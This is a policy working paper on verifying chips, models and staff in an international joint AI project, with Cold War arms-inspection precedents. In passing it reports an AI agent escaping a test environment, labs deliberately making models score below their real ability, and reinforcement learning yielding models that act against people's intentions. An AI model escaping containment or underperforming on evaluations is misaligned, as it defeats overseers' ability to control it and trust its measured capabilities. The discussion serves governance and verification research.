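A chip can reveal the most about its own work, but a partner may not trust the company that made it. Taps and sensors partly avoid this problem because both sides can inspect a simple device before installing it. They can also be added to existing chips. A precise system might still need one device per chip, and therefore millions of devices. The inspected state would also want proof that the devices were not being used to spy on it.

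*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes a way to reduce that risk. The taps would record what the chips did, but the inspectors would receive only a signed "hash" of the record, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the contents. The inspected state would keep the full record. Later, the inspectors could pick random parts and ask the state to feed them into a secure computer for checking. If the state had altered those parts in the meantime, they would no longer match the hash.

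For a joint project, this equipment would be most useful in data centres that a state shares between the project and its own users, because it could show whether the project received the hours it was promised. Taps and meters don't help with hidden sites, so Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, or making servers that stop working unless they are used within the rules. They treat satellite images as a supplement, because a determined state could put a data centre underground or disguise it as another kind of building.

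Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, because models can increasingly be trained across many small sites. Tracking works best for chips that have not yet left the factory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would combine mandatory reports, supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence and inspections of suspicious sites to track existing chips. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to find this way, because their owners have already tried to keep them out of the records.

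By the second half of 2026, engineers had begun to build the monitoring equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, was building a pilot that would put network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and rerun work to check it against what the operator had declared. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team was trying to defeat the monitoring and would publish its results, including failures.

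Amodo gave no results from either project. The projects were therefore evidence that companies could install such equipment on a few racks, but not that it would catch a government trying to cheat. A data centre with 100,000 chips would have thousands of racks, many kinds of work running at once, and a much better-funded opponent. In 2025 Baker and colleagues expected that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress, and the pilots had so far given little reason to doubt this.

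### How large a hidden cluster would have to be

Partners do not have to find every chip if they can agree on how large a hidden cluster must be to be dangerous. One way to judge this is by how long the cluster would take to train a model. The table assumes that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which makes training faster than more precise formats do, and run without interruption at 40% of their maximum speed.

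| Hidden cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 35 hours | 5 months | 4 years |
| 81,000 (Horinger) | 4 hours | 18 days | 6 months |
| 660,000 (estimate of smuggled chips) | 32 minutes | 2 days | 3 weeks |

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would then have to find clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, and the evidence on Chinese and American compute gives no reason to think they could. Baker and colleagues focus on thousands of chips running for several months. Running 5,000 H100s for three months would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 30 times the draft treaty's limit. If only runs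 of 10²⁷ operations matter, partners could ignore anything much smaller than Horinger.

That last standard is probably too relaxed for a joint project. A secret lab that started from the project's latest model might overtake the project with a much smaller training run. But the lab would also need chips for experiments and for running the finished model, so a very small cluster is less useful than the table suggests.

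Partners are more likely to find a dangerous cluster in time if the state constructs new buildings for it. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building began operating in June 2025, so anyone watching by satellite had 20 months to ask questions. But once 81,000 H100-equivalents are running, they can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in only 18 days, so inspectors would have to find the site during construction. If a state put the chips in existing buildings, there might be no construction to see.

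The Supermicro case gives some idea of how long it can take to trace chips. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, according to Epoch AI. If these had the same mix of chips as the rest of the alleged scheme, they provided about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in seven weeks. The public learned of the charges in March 2026, ten months later. US officials had put a hold on shipments to the buyer well before then, but the chips already delivered were still in China.

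Untracked chips would become less of a worry over time for partners who mainly fear losing a race. The estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the partners registered every new chip from then on, and the world's stock grew 2.5-fold each year, those chips would be only about 0.2% of the total after three years, and a secret lab that relied on them would keep falling further behind.

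This would be less reassuring to partners who fear that a secret lab could build something dangerous even if it is behind. The old chips could still do as much work as before, and better algorithms would let them train a more capable model with the same amount of compute. Baker and colleagues think that nobody can prevent violations at a fixed level of compute or capability forever, and that verification can at best give governments time to prepare their defences.

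## Can a partner tell whether it received the best model?

If a state hands over a model and says it is the best one it has, its partners cannot confirm this by testing that model alone. They would also have to compare it with every other model in the country, including any the state has not disclosed. The state has nothing it could show them to prove the claim, although the discovery of a single better model would disprove it.

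The state could deceive its partners without hidden chips. A lab could train a second model in a data centre that inspectors visit every week, and keep the weights on a few hard drives.

### Checking a delivered model

The simplest check is to run the weights on machines that both sides control. This shows whether the file is a working model, how fast it runs and how many chips each copy needs. The partners can also record the file's hash, so that nobody can swap the file unnoticed between the test and the handover. Remote access is much weaker evidence, because the lab controls the computer running the model and could later switch to a different one.

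A state may refuse to hand over its weights before its partner does the same, while the partner may refuse to accept weights it has not tested. Harack and colleagues suggest confidential computing, in which a chip protects data even from the people operating the machine. Both sides first read the test program. The lab then loads its model, the partner loads its test questions, and only the agreed result comes out. Nvidia's H100 already has this feature, but someone with physical access to the machine might defeat it, so both sides would have to guard the building. They would also have to decide whether to allow a human examiner, who could follow up on a strange answer but might also remember secrets.

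The partner can use secret questions to test what the model can do when the lab has had no chance to train it on the answers, but it needs a lot of them. Suppose a lab says its model solves 80% of a certain type of problem. With 400 questions, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the partner could not confidently tell a model that solves 80% from one that solves 83%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 6,100 questions, and hard questions are expensive to write.

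Even a long test covers only a small part of what a model might do. Harack and colleagues describe a similar problem that arose when the United States considered sharing technology to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. Pakistan's government worried that the technology might also let Washington stop it from using those weapons, and no method available at the time could show whether it would. A government might have the same worry about a rival's model, especially if the joint project used that model to write its code.

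The partner can also repeat part of the training. The lab has to provide its data, code and settings, and copies of the model saved at regular intervals during training. The partner picks a saved copy at random, trains it for one more interval and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. The two will rarely be identical, because chips can round numbers slightly differently from run to run.

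The arithmetic is the same as for sampling chips. If the lab invented 5% of the intervals, repeating 59 random ones gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that is false. If the whole run has 10,000 equal intervals, this takes only about 0.6% of the original compute. Passing the check is good evidence that the lab made the model the way it described. The check would expose a lab that had taken someone else's model and invented a history for it.

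The partner should then compare the delivered weights with the training record. The weights should match the last saved copy. If the record shows that training continued after them, the lab has delivered an early version. The record has to cover both main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results. Without a record of the second stage, a lab could deliver a model that had finished pretraining but only part of its reinforcement learning, and the partner might not notice.

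A training record can also contain clues to other models. Labs often train one model partly on text written by another, so the data might include text from a model the partner has never heard of. The data centre's logs might also show twice as much computing as the training record explains. There may be an innocent explanation, since experiments and customers use a lot of compute. These clues are the only part of the four checks that helps the partner judge whether the lab has disclosed all its models, and a lab could avoid leaving them by keeping its secret model entirely separate.

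### Perplexity as a yardstick

Partners need a common measure to rank the models they receive. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs should use it to compare models (Pachocki, 2026). The essay included OpenAI's own scores, although Pachocki acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

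Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made perplexity part of a wider plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Under the plan, labs would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

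As a model reads a text, it gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are often fragments of words.) If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the n words that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about each word in a text, so lower is better. If a model gives the first word of a two-word text a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words. Labs usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models.

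Perplexity would be convenient for a joint project because partners would not have to write thousands of exam questions. Any text that the lab has never seen already contains the answers. A long text would also give a much more precise result than a few hundred questions.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main drawback is that loss measures only pretraining, and labs have made large gains through reinforcement learning. He combined OpenAI's loss figures with scores from an index that Anthropic uses to measure overall capability. The numbers below are from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026).

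| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

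Kaplan also objected that a lab could, with almost no effort, make a model score below its real ability. He expected a limit on pretraining to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

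The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made the point about pretraining a few days before Kaplan. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that OpenAI's scores show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Anyone judging OpenAI by these scores alone would have thought it had made hardly any progress in that time.

The two companies' published losses are not comparable with each other either. OpenAI tested its models on text from its own codebase, while Anthropic used different data and units. Labs also split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss.

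Kaplan would therefore also measure overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. For overall capability, he suggested an index like the one Epoch AI publishes. It combines results from many tests, using a method from educational testing that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. But Anthropic's version relies mostly on tests that the company keeps private, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. A partner could not currently use either lab's published numbers to compare an American model with a Chinese one.

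### Could a score define a pledge?

A joint project could compare the models because it would have their weights. It could test every model on the same secret text and calculate the loss per character, so that differences in how they split text into tokens would not affect the comparison. Each state would have to deliver a copy of its model from the end of pretraining as well as the finished one, since reinforcement learning changes how a model predicts text.

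A state could then pledge a model that reaches a minimum score. The partners could check this on their own premises, much as they could with a fixed-amount pledge of chips. It would also reverse the incentive that concerned Kaplan, which was for a lab to make its model look weak to stay under a limit. The lab would now want its model to look strong, so the main danger would be that it had prepared the model for the test. Secret questions are a reasonable defence against that.

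The minimum in a pledge should combine loss with tests of the finished model. If OpenAI had pledged to deliver whichever of the four models in the table had the lowest loss, it could have handed over GPT-4.5 and kept o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index.

Any minimum would also go out of date quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's scores for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, a lab that delivers a three-month-old model is keeping back as much pretraining progress as it used to make in 21 months. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is short. But if it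 is even half as large as it looks, a delay of a few months matters a great deal.

A minimum score does little to verify a full pledge, because a model can pass easily while the lab has a better one. Partners could compare each delivery with the lab's earlier models and become suspicious if progress suddenly slowed. However, this would not detect a lab that always delivered its models three months late, because its progress would look steady.

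### Models that labs keep to themselves

American labs have recently provided good evidence that they have stronger models than they release. Anthropic's charts end with three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). None was public when Kaplan's article appeared, and the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. OpenAI's scores also included an unreleased model from November. Constantin reported that in September OpenAI paused training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment.

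There is less public evidence that Chinese labs have unreleased models. Alibaba did not release the weights of its strongest recent model, but customers can use it, so it is not secret. Chinese labs have the same reasons as American ones to test a model before they sell it, so they very probably have unreleased models too.

Even an honest lab that is still developing AI will usually have something in training or testing that is better than its current product. A promise to hand over "the best model" is therefore ambiguous, and the lab might reasonably leave out a model that has finished pretraining but has months of reinforcement learning ahead.

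The size of a lab's data centres has become a less reliable guide to what models it has. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and often far less, according to 机器之心. Outsiders had generally assumed much higher figures. Epoch AI explains that better software lets labs reach the same capability with less compute.

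McCandlish's figure also makes a small hidden cluster more worrying. At 40% of their maximum speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months with 8-bit arithmetic, or in nine to ten months with the more precise 16-bit format. A secret lab would need more chips for its experiments, as well as Anthropic's knowledge of how to train efficiently. With that knowledge, it might train a frontier model on a cluster that would be hard to find by satellite.

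People with access to a lab can learn much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the missing evidence. It also reported that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it.

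A partner in a joint project would have the easier task of checking whether the lab has a better model than the one it delivered. Evaluators who could see the lab's training runs and talk to its staff would probably find out. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has said that it will give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. It has also begun to report how it divides its compute among different kinds of work, which could make a large undeclared training run harder to hide.

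But these are voluntary steps by one company. The public knows about Anthropic's three internal models because Kaplan put them on a chart, and nobody outside the company could tell from the chart whether there was a fourth. A joint lab that had to remain the best in the world would face the same uncertainty about undisclosed models.

### Know-how and distillation

Even with the best model in the country, a joint project might not be able to make a better one. If Anthropic can train frontier models with much less compute than outsiders expected, a good part of its advantage must be knowledge of how to train them. Some of that knowledge is in its code and practice environments, and some is only in its researchers' heads.

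Harack and colleagues list four ways to check that knowledge is authentic. A partner can repeat the work, question the people who did it, examine the process and computer systems behind it, or compare the knowledge with what its own intelligence services and trusted allies know. For a training recipe, repeating the work is probably the best check. Engineers from the joint project would train a small model from the lab's written instructions, without the lab's help.

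Loss is more useful in this test than as a measure of the finished model. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If the engineers' small model has a clearly higher loss than the lab recorded for the same amount of compute, the instructions are missing something. The test would not cover reinforcement learning, for which the lab would also have to hand over its practice environments. It could also miss tricks that matter only when many thousands of chips work together.

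A lab might also be unable to repeat its own results without outside help. Many labs use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

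Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in the account they give, because the American one supports tighter restrictions and the Chinese one protects the labs' reputation.

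The value of a Chinese pledge would depend partly on how much the pledged lab had relied on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If it relied heavily on distillation, its model could pass every test on delivery, but its engineers might be unable to advance the frontier once they had no stronger model to learn from. If distillation was only a minor help, the lab would bring research ability of its own. A partner could investigate by searching the training data for outputs of American models, then repeating part of the training without them to measure how much worse the resulting model is.

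Distillation would remain a problem after the labs merged. Forethought's plan to encrypt the project's weights and divide them among the founders would make it hard for one state to steal the model. But a state that could query the model enough times could train a secret model on its answers, without ever having the weights.

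## Can staff be pledged and checked?

The simplest pledge of staff is a number of people, but a headcount is a poor measure of the know-how a joint project receives.

The credits that developers publish for their models show why. Baker and colleagues counted the people named as contributors to three of them:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
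| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

OpenAI could have sent 200 of the people it credited for GPT-4 to a joint project without including any core contributors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each chose whom to credit, and OpenAI's list leaves out the Microsoft staff who helped with the computing infrastructure. A pledge of 300 researchers would therefore exceed the number OpenAI credited for GPT-4, but would be only about a quarter of the number Google DeepMind credited for Gemini.

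AI makes the count even less useful, because it does a growing share of the labs' research and coding. An engineer who used a powerful unreleased model at their lab may get much less done with a weaker one at the project. A lab could also send many people whose work AI has mostly taken over, and lose little output.

### Measuring what people bring

A better pledge would name the people, or at least their roles, such as whoever has led pretraining for the past year. The partners would then have to check that these people are who their government says they are. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at their publications and social media, testing whether they know what someone in that role should know, and checking whether the team is a normal size for its work. They designed these checks for choosing whom to interview, but a partner could also use them for staff who join a project. If a state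 sent impostors or left out important people, members of the group could reveal it.

Publications are a weak guide to which researchers matter most to a lab now, because someone who stops publishing may be doing its most sensitive work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project partly because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

Code records are more current. Software teams keep a history of who changed which file and when, so a partner could look for the people who wrote the code that training depends on. But the history may credit an engineer with code that AI wrote, and a researcher who mainly decides which experiments to run may barely appear in it. The lab could also edit the history before showing it to anyone.

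Time on site is easy to record, and recording it prevents a state from counting part-time visitors as full-time staff. A hundred engineers who visit for one week in four provide no more working time than 25 who stay. But attendance records do not show whether the engineers are sharing what they know.

The best test is probably whether the people sent can reproduce their lab's results. The partners would choose a recent result, give the team computers and the lab's usual tools, and ask it to repeat the work on a small scale without contacting colleagues at home. Success would show that the team had brought the necessary know-how. If the team failed, the partners could let it send written questions to those colleagues and keep a record of the questions. If it kept needing answers from the same person, the partners would know whom to ask for next.

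A team can pass even this test by reproducing every result its lab has disclosed, while keeping quiet about a better method. Passing is therefore much stronger evidence that the contribution is authentic than that it is complete.

### Volunteers and assigned staff

A US president could not simply send a lab's researchers to a joint project, because they can resign. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

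OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but it could not keep the company together without the staff. A government that forced a lab into a project its researchers disliked could have the same problem. OpenAI's employees were in an unusually strong position because Microsoft had offered to hire them all. If a treaty banned frontier training outside the project, researchers would have fewer places to go. Some might still leave AI research, and others might welcome the project.

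China can probably assign people more easily, but has been making it harder for them to leave the country. In 2025 the authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not ban such trips, according to The Wall Street Journal. By May 2026 some AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Beijing had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state firms, but applying them to private companies was unusual.

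Two sets of restrictions followed in September. Public rules that took effect on the 15th allow exit bans on people who endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The state-run China Daily, quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), said the rules were aimed more narrowly at people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that might threaten that security. Later that month, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. A Taiwanese summary of that report, 吳's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (2026), adds that travel is not completely banned, that the list of people covered is expected to grow, and that it is unclear whether the same rule applies to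 every listed person's family.

Beijing could exempt people it sends to a joint project. But if the project were abroad, Beijing could also withdraw its staff one at a time by stopping them from returning after visits home. The family rule creates a less visible problem, because an engineer in Geneva whose children need official permission to leave China may be guarded with foreign colleagues even if nobody has made a threat.

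The travel list would be useful to a partner that could see it. Bloomberg reports that officials add people based on their importance to the country, not only their seniority or employer. If a Chinese delegation included few people from the list, Beijing would probably have kept its best researchers at home. For that reason, Beijing is unlikely to share the list.

Staff who are compelled to join may also share little of what they know. An assigned engineer can attend every meeting and volunteer nothing, whereas someone who chose to join has more reason to make the project work. So while China may fill its places more easily, the United States may get more from the people who agree to go.

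### What staff could reveal

Researchers could also help partners find out what a state has held back. Baker and colleagues propose three people-based layers for this purpose.

Under a proposed whistleblower programme, the inspected state would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the state could not tell from the visits who had talked. Employees who don't know about a violation might still know something that contradicts their employer's declaration, so they would each use a computer there to read the parts about their own work. Both sides would supervise the computer without seeing its screen. If the declaration said that a cluster had served customers throughout March, an engineer who spent March training a model on it would know this was false.

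Baker and colleagues would add incentives, including money and asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that their information helps it collect, and it awarded them about $600 million in 2023. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree on inspectors' questions in advance. Employees could then report an inspector who asked for anything else.

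Interviews might also expose lies by people who do not intend to reveal anything, because a group that has agreed on a lie may tell it inconsistently. Intelligence agencies do not need the inspected state's cooperation, but Harack and colleagues point out that a government may be unable to use what its spies discover, since revealing it could expose the source.

The chance of success depends heavily on how many people know. The formula for sampling chips also gives the chance that at least one of them reveals a hidden effort:

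| Chance that each person reveals it | 5 people know | 20 people know | 85 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 57% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | almost 100% |

The probabilities are invented, and the formula assumes that people decide independently. A credible threat could silence everyone at once, which would make the true chances lower.

A secret data centre would need builders, electricians, chip suppliers, accountants and researchers. Training a better model in a known data centre takes far fewer people, so personal testimony is weakest where the other checks are also weak. Automation could shrink the group further. A team the size of GPT-4's 85 core contributors would be hard to keep quiet, but five people directing AI systems that do the research might keep the secret. Baker and colleagues mention that states could require AI systems that do engineering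 work to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating state would have to remove that training, which might take only one or two more people.

People who might know about cheating are easier to identify when the cheating requires rare skills. A state would probably need specialists in hardware security to defeat monitoring built into chips. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 of these researchers, including graduate students, and another estimated at least 200 in Europe. Inspectors could realistically offer most of them a private conversation.

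### Why fear makes denials worthless

Harack and colleagues doubt that any of this would work against a determined state. Such a state can hide the violation from everyone in the whistleblower programme, tell only people it trusts, or privately threaten potential whistleblowers or their families. A state that has made no threats cannot prove that it hasn't, so its partners may distrust even honest testimony. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that whistleblowing can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects.

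If a company hid chips from its own government, the government would want the company's employees to report it, and could reward and protect them. Whistleblowing in China might therefore work quite well against hoarding by companies but badly against hoarding by the state.

The interviews with Iraqi weapons scientists before the 2003 war are a hard test of both arguments. A Security Council resolution gave UN inspectors the right to interview scientists privately, but the scientists still had to agree. UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* reports that the UN commission searching for chemical and biological weapons and missiles had by then asked 13 people for private interviews. None of the interviews had taken place, and the two people approached most recently had insisted on a witness.

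The Iraqi government then agreed, under UN pressure, to allow private interviews. By 18 February the commission had held only three interviews without a tape recorder, according to Reuters. Inspectors thought government minders and recordings inhibited the scientists. A recording may also have protected the scientists, who could use it to show they had said nothing disloyal.

By 7 March, 10 of the 38 people asked had accepted the commission's terms, seven of them in the previous week. These figures come from Security Council statements by Blix, the commission's head, collected with *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (Blix, 2003). Blix considered the interviews useful but said it was difficult to rule out undue influence inside Iraq, and he planned to request interviews abroad. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the war began the next day.

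Nuclear inspectors had similar trouble. Iraq gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of 430 key technical staff from its past programme, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. The agency interviewed 17 people. At first they refused to appear without an Iraqi observer, then they came alone but asked for a recording, and in the end two agreed to talk privately without a recording. Even so, most of the interviews significantly improved the agency's understanding.

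The episode supports Harack and colleagues on the main point. Iraq no longer had the weapons, so a scientist who said there were none was telling the truth. But a frightened scientist would have said the same if there were weapons, so the denial was almost worthless to inspectors as evidence. After the war, Blix said that interviews had always been "somewhat problematic" because people might know what the "brutal regime" wanted to hear.

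The Iraqi case also supports part of Baker and colleagues' design. The government could see which Iraqis accepted private interviews. Regular visits by every relevant employee would remove that problem, though they would not protect anyone's family. But Saddam Hussein's Iraq was an extreme case, and Chinese AI researchers probably have much less to fear from an awkward answer.

The names were useful even when the people said little. Iraq named many of the people who had helped destroy its weapons in 1991. Blix reasoned that if Iraq knew in such detail who had taken part, it must also have records of what they had destroyed. Partners in a joint project could likewise ask for the work records of everyone on a staff list.

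### Working together

Secondments, in which researchers move to another organisation for months or years, might reveal more than interviews. Pretending to be ignorant every day for a year is much harder than doing so for an hour-long interview. In a mixed team, an American engineer would see whether a Chinese colleague was surprised by a method or had plainly used it before. Colleagues might also mention an undeclared model, or wonder why a well-known researcher had disappeared from view.

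But people working at the joint project mostly see the work done there. To learn about the home labs, the partners would have to place staff inside them, and a state could still put its secret team somewhere else.

Each side would also have reasons to fear these arrangements. American officials would worry that Chinese researchers would take methods home, especially since Chinese law requires citizens to support intelligence work. A visitor to an American lab might learn about its military customers. The labs would worry about losing staff to one another.

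China would worry about recruitment and defection. Beijing might see the asylum that Baker and colleagues would offer to whistleblowers as an invitation for its best engineers to leave. Harack and colleagues add that a state might not want to reveal even where its key people live and work. The United States has had similar fears, and it restricted the travel and contacts of Manhattan Project scientists.

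The partners would also have to decide how long staff should stay. Someone who left a Chinese lab two years ago knows little about what it is doing now. If researchers rotated every six months, new arrivals could reveal more about current work at their home labs, but those returning would take the project's latest methods with them.

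## Can inspection be reciprocal when some labs are private?

Partners would need a legal right of entry before they could place staff in one another's labs or count the chips in one another's data centres. The Chinese government could order a lab to let inspectors in, but the owner of a private lab in the United States could refuse, and a judge might support the refusal. Two states could therefore sign the same inspection clause but give each other very different amounts of access. American negotiators faced this problem in the 1980s when they tried to write inspection rules for chemical weapons.

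### The "open invitation" of 1984

On 18 April 1984, Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty banning chemical weapons to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. According to the conference's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he said that states had to know that others had destroyed their declared stocks and factories and had no undeclared ones. He called undeclared sites "our most formidable challenge". Plants that make chemical weapons look much like plants that make pesticides, so inspectors would have to go inside.

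Bush proposed an "open invitation" under which each state would open all its "military or government-owned or government-controlled facilities" to international inspectors at short notice. According to UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a late-1980s guide to the talks, Article X of the draft would give a state 48 hours' notice of an inspection at a government site and no right to refuse it. A panel of five countries, including the two superpowers, would also have to initiate each Article X inspection. Article XI covered all other sites, including private ones, and allowed a state to refuse.

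The drafters treated government and private sites differently because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". They thought searching a government site would be reasonable, but a private owner could demand a good reason for a search.

The Soviet state owned practically all of Soviet industry, so Article X would have opened every Soviet chemical plant but only a small part of the American industry. A 1984 Soviet pamphlet, reprinted by the Marxists Internet Archive as *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, called this condition "absolutely unacceptable". It also pointed out that Washington wanted private companies to keep the right to make highly toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. The exemption would therefore have protected some of the plants most capable of making weapons from inspection.

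The pamphlet is propaganda that accuses the United States of trying to wreck the talks, but its objection was sound, and Washington conceded part of it. UNIDIR records that in April 1986 the United States extended Article X to any facility, public or private, that supplied goods or services to a government. Moscow still wanted access to all private plants, including those that American multinationals owned abroad.

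The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, largely settled the argument in Moscow's favour. A state that suspects another of a violation can demand a "challenge" inspection of "any facility or location" on the other's territory, as the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* complains.

### Washington's retreat in 1987

The talks on intermediate-range missiles tested the American position more directly, and Washington eventually withdrew its own demand for inspections at any time and place. Under its original proposal of March 1987, neither side could refuse a visit. Washington also wanted about 200 inspectors on each side, stationed permanently at between six and 14 missile facilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*. An American official admitted that the Soviets could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters,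 but expected both sides to show restraint because Washington would then ask to see the KGB's.

Few American officials thought Moscow would accept the whole package. But in April, Mikhail Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more extensive verification regime than Washington was prepared to accept. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, describes the American side as surprised.

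By late August, the Reagan administration no longer wanted permanent inspectors at missile production, assembly and maintenance plants, and wanted sharp limits on short-notice visits. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reports that the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Energy Department had asked to keep areas with sensitive equipment off limits. Britain and West Germany objected to Soviet visits near their own bases. Officials also justified the change by saying that Moscow had agreed in July to give up these missiles worldwide, so it would have to destroy the plants that a hidden force would need.

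Private ownership was a minor issue in this retreat. Senator Dale Bumpers had said in the spring that Congress would have to pass a law before Soviet inspectors could enter private plants, but Pentagon officials doubted that a law was needed. The final treaty shows that a private owner need not be an obstacle. For up to 13 years, it allowed Soviet inspectors to live beside a Hercules-owned plant in Magna, Utah, and American inspectors to live beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia.

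It is also uncertain whether Moscow would have gone through with unlimited inspections, since it risked little by offering them to a rival that was about to decline. On the eve of a ministerial meeting in September, the American proposals still included visits to weapons facilities that the Soviets were reluctant to accept, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Urges Stringent Rules to Verify Nuclear Arms Pact*. Time reported that a Soviet spokesman had also praised the softer American line.

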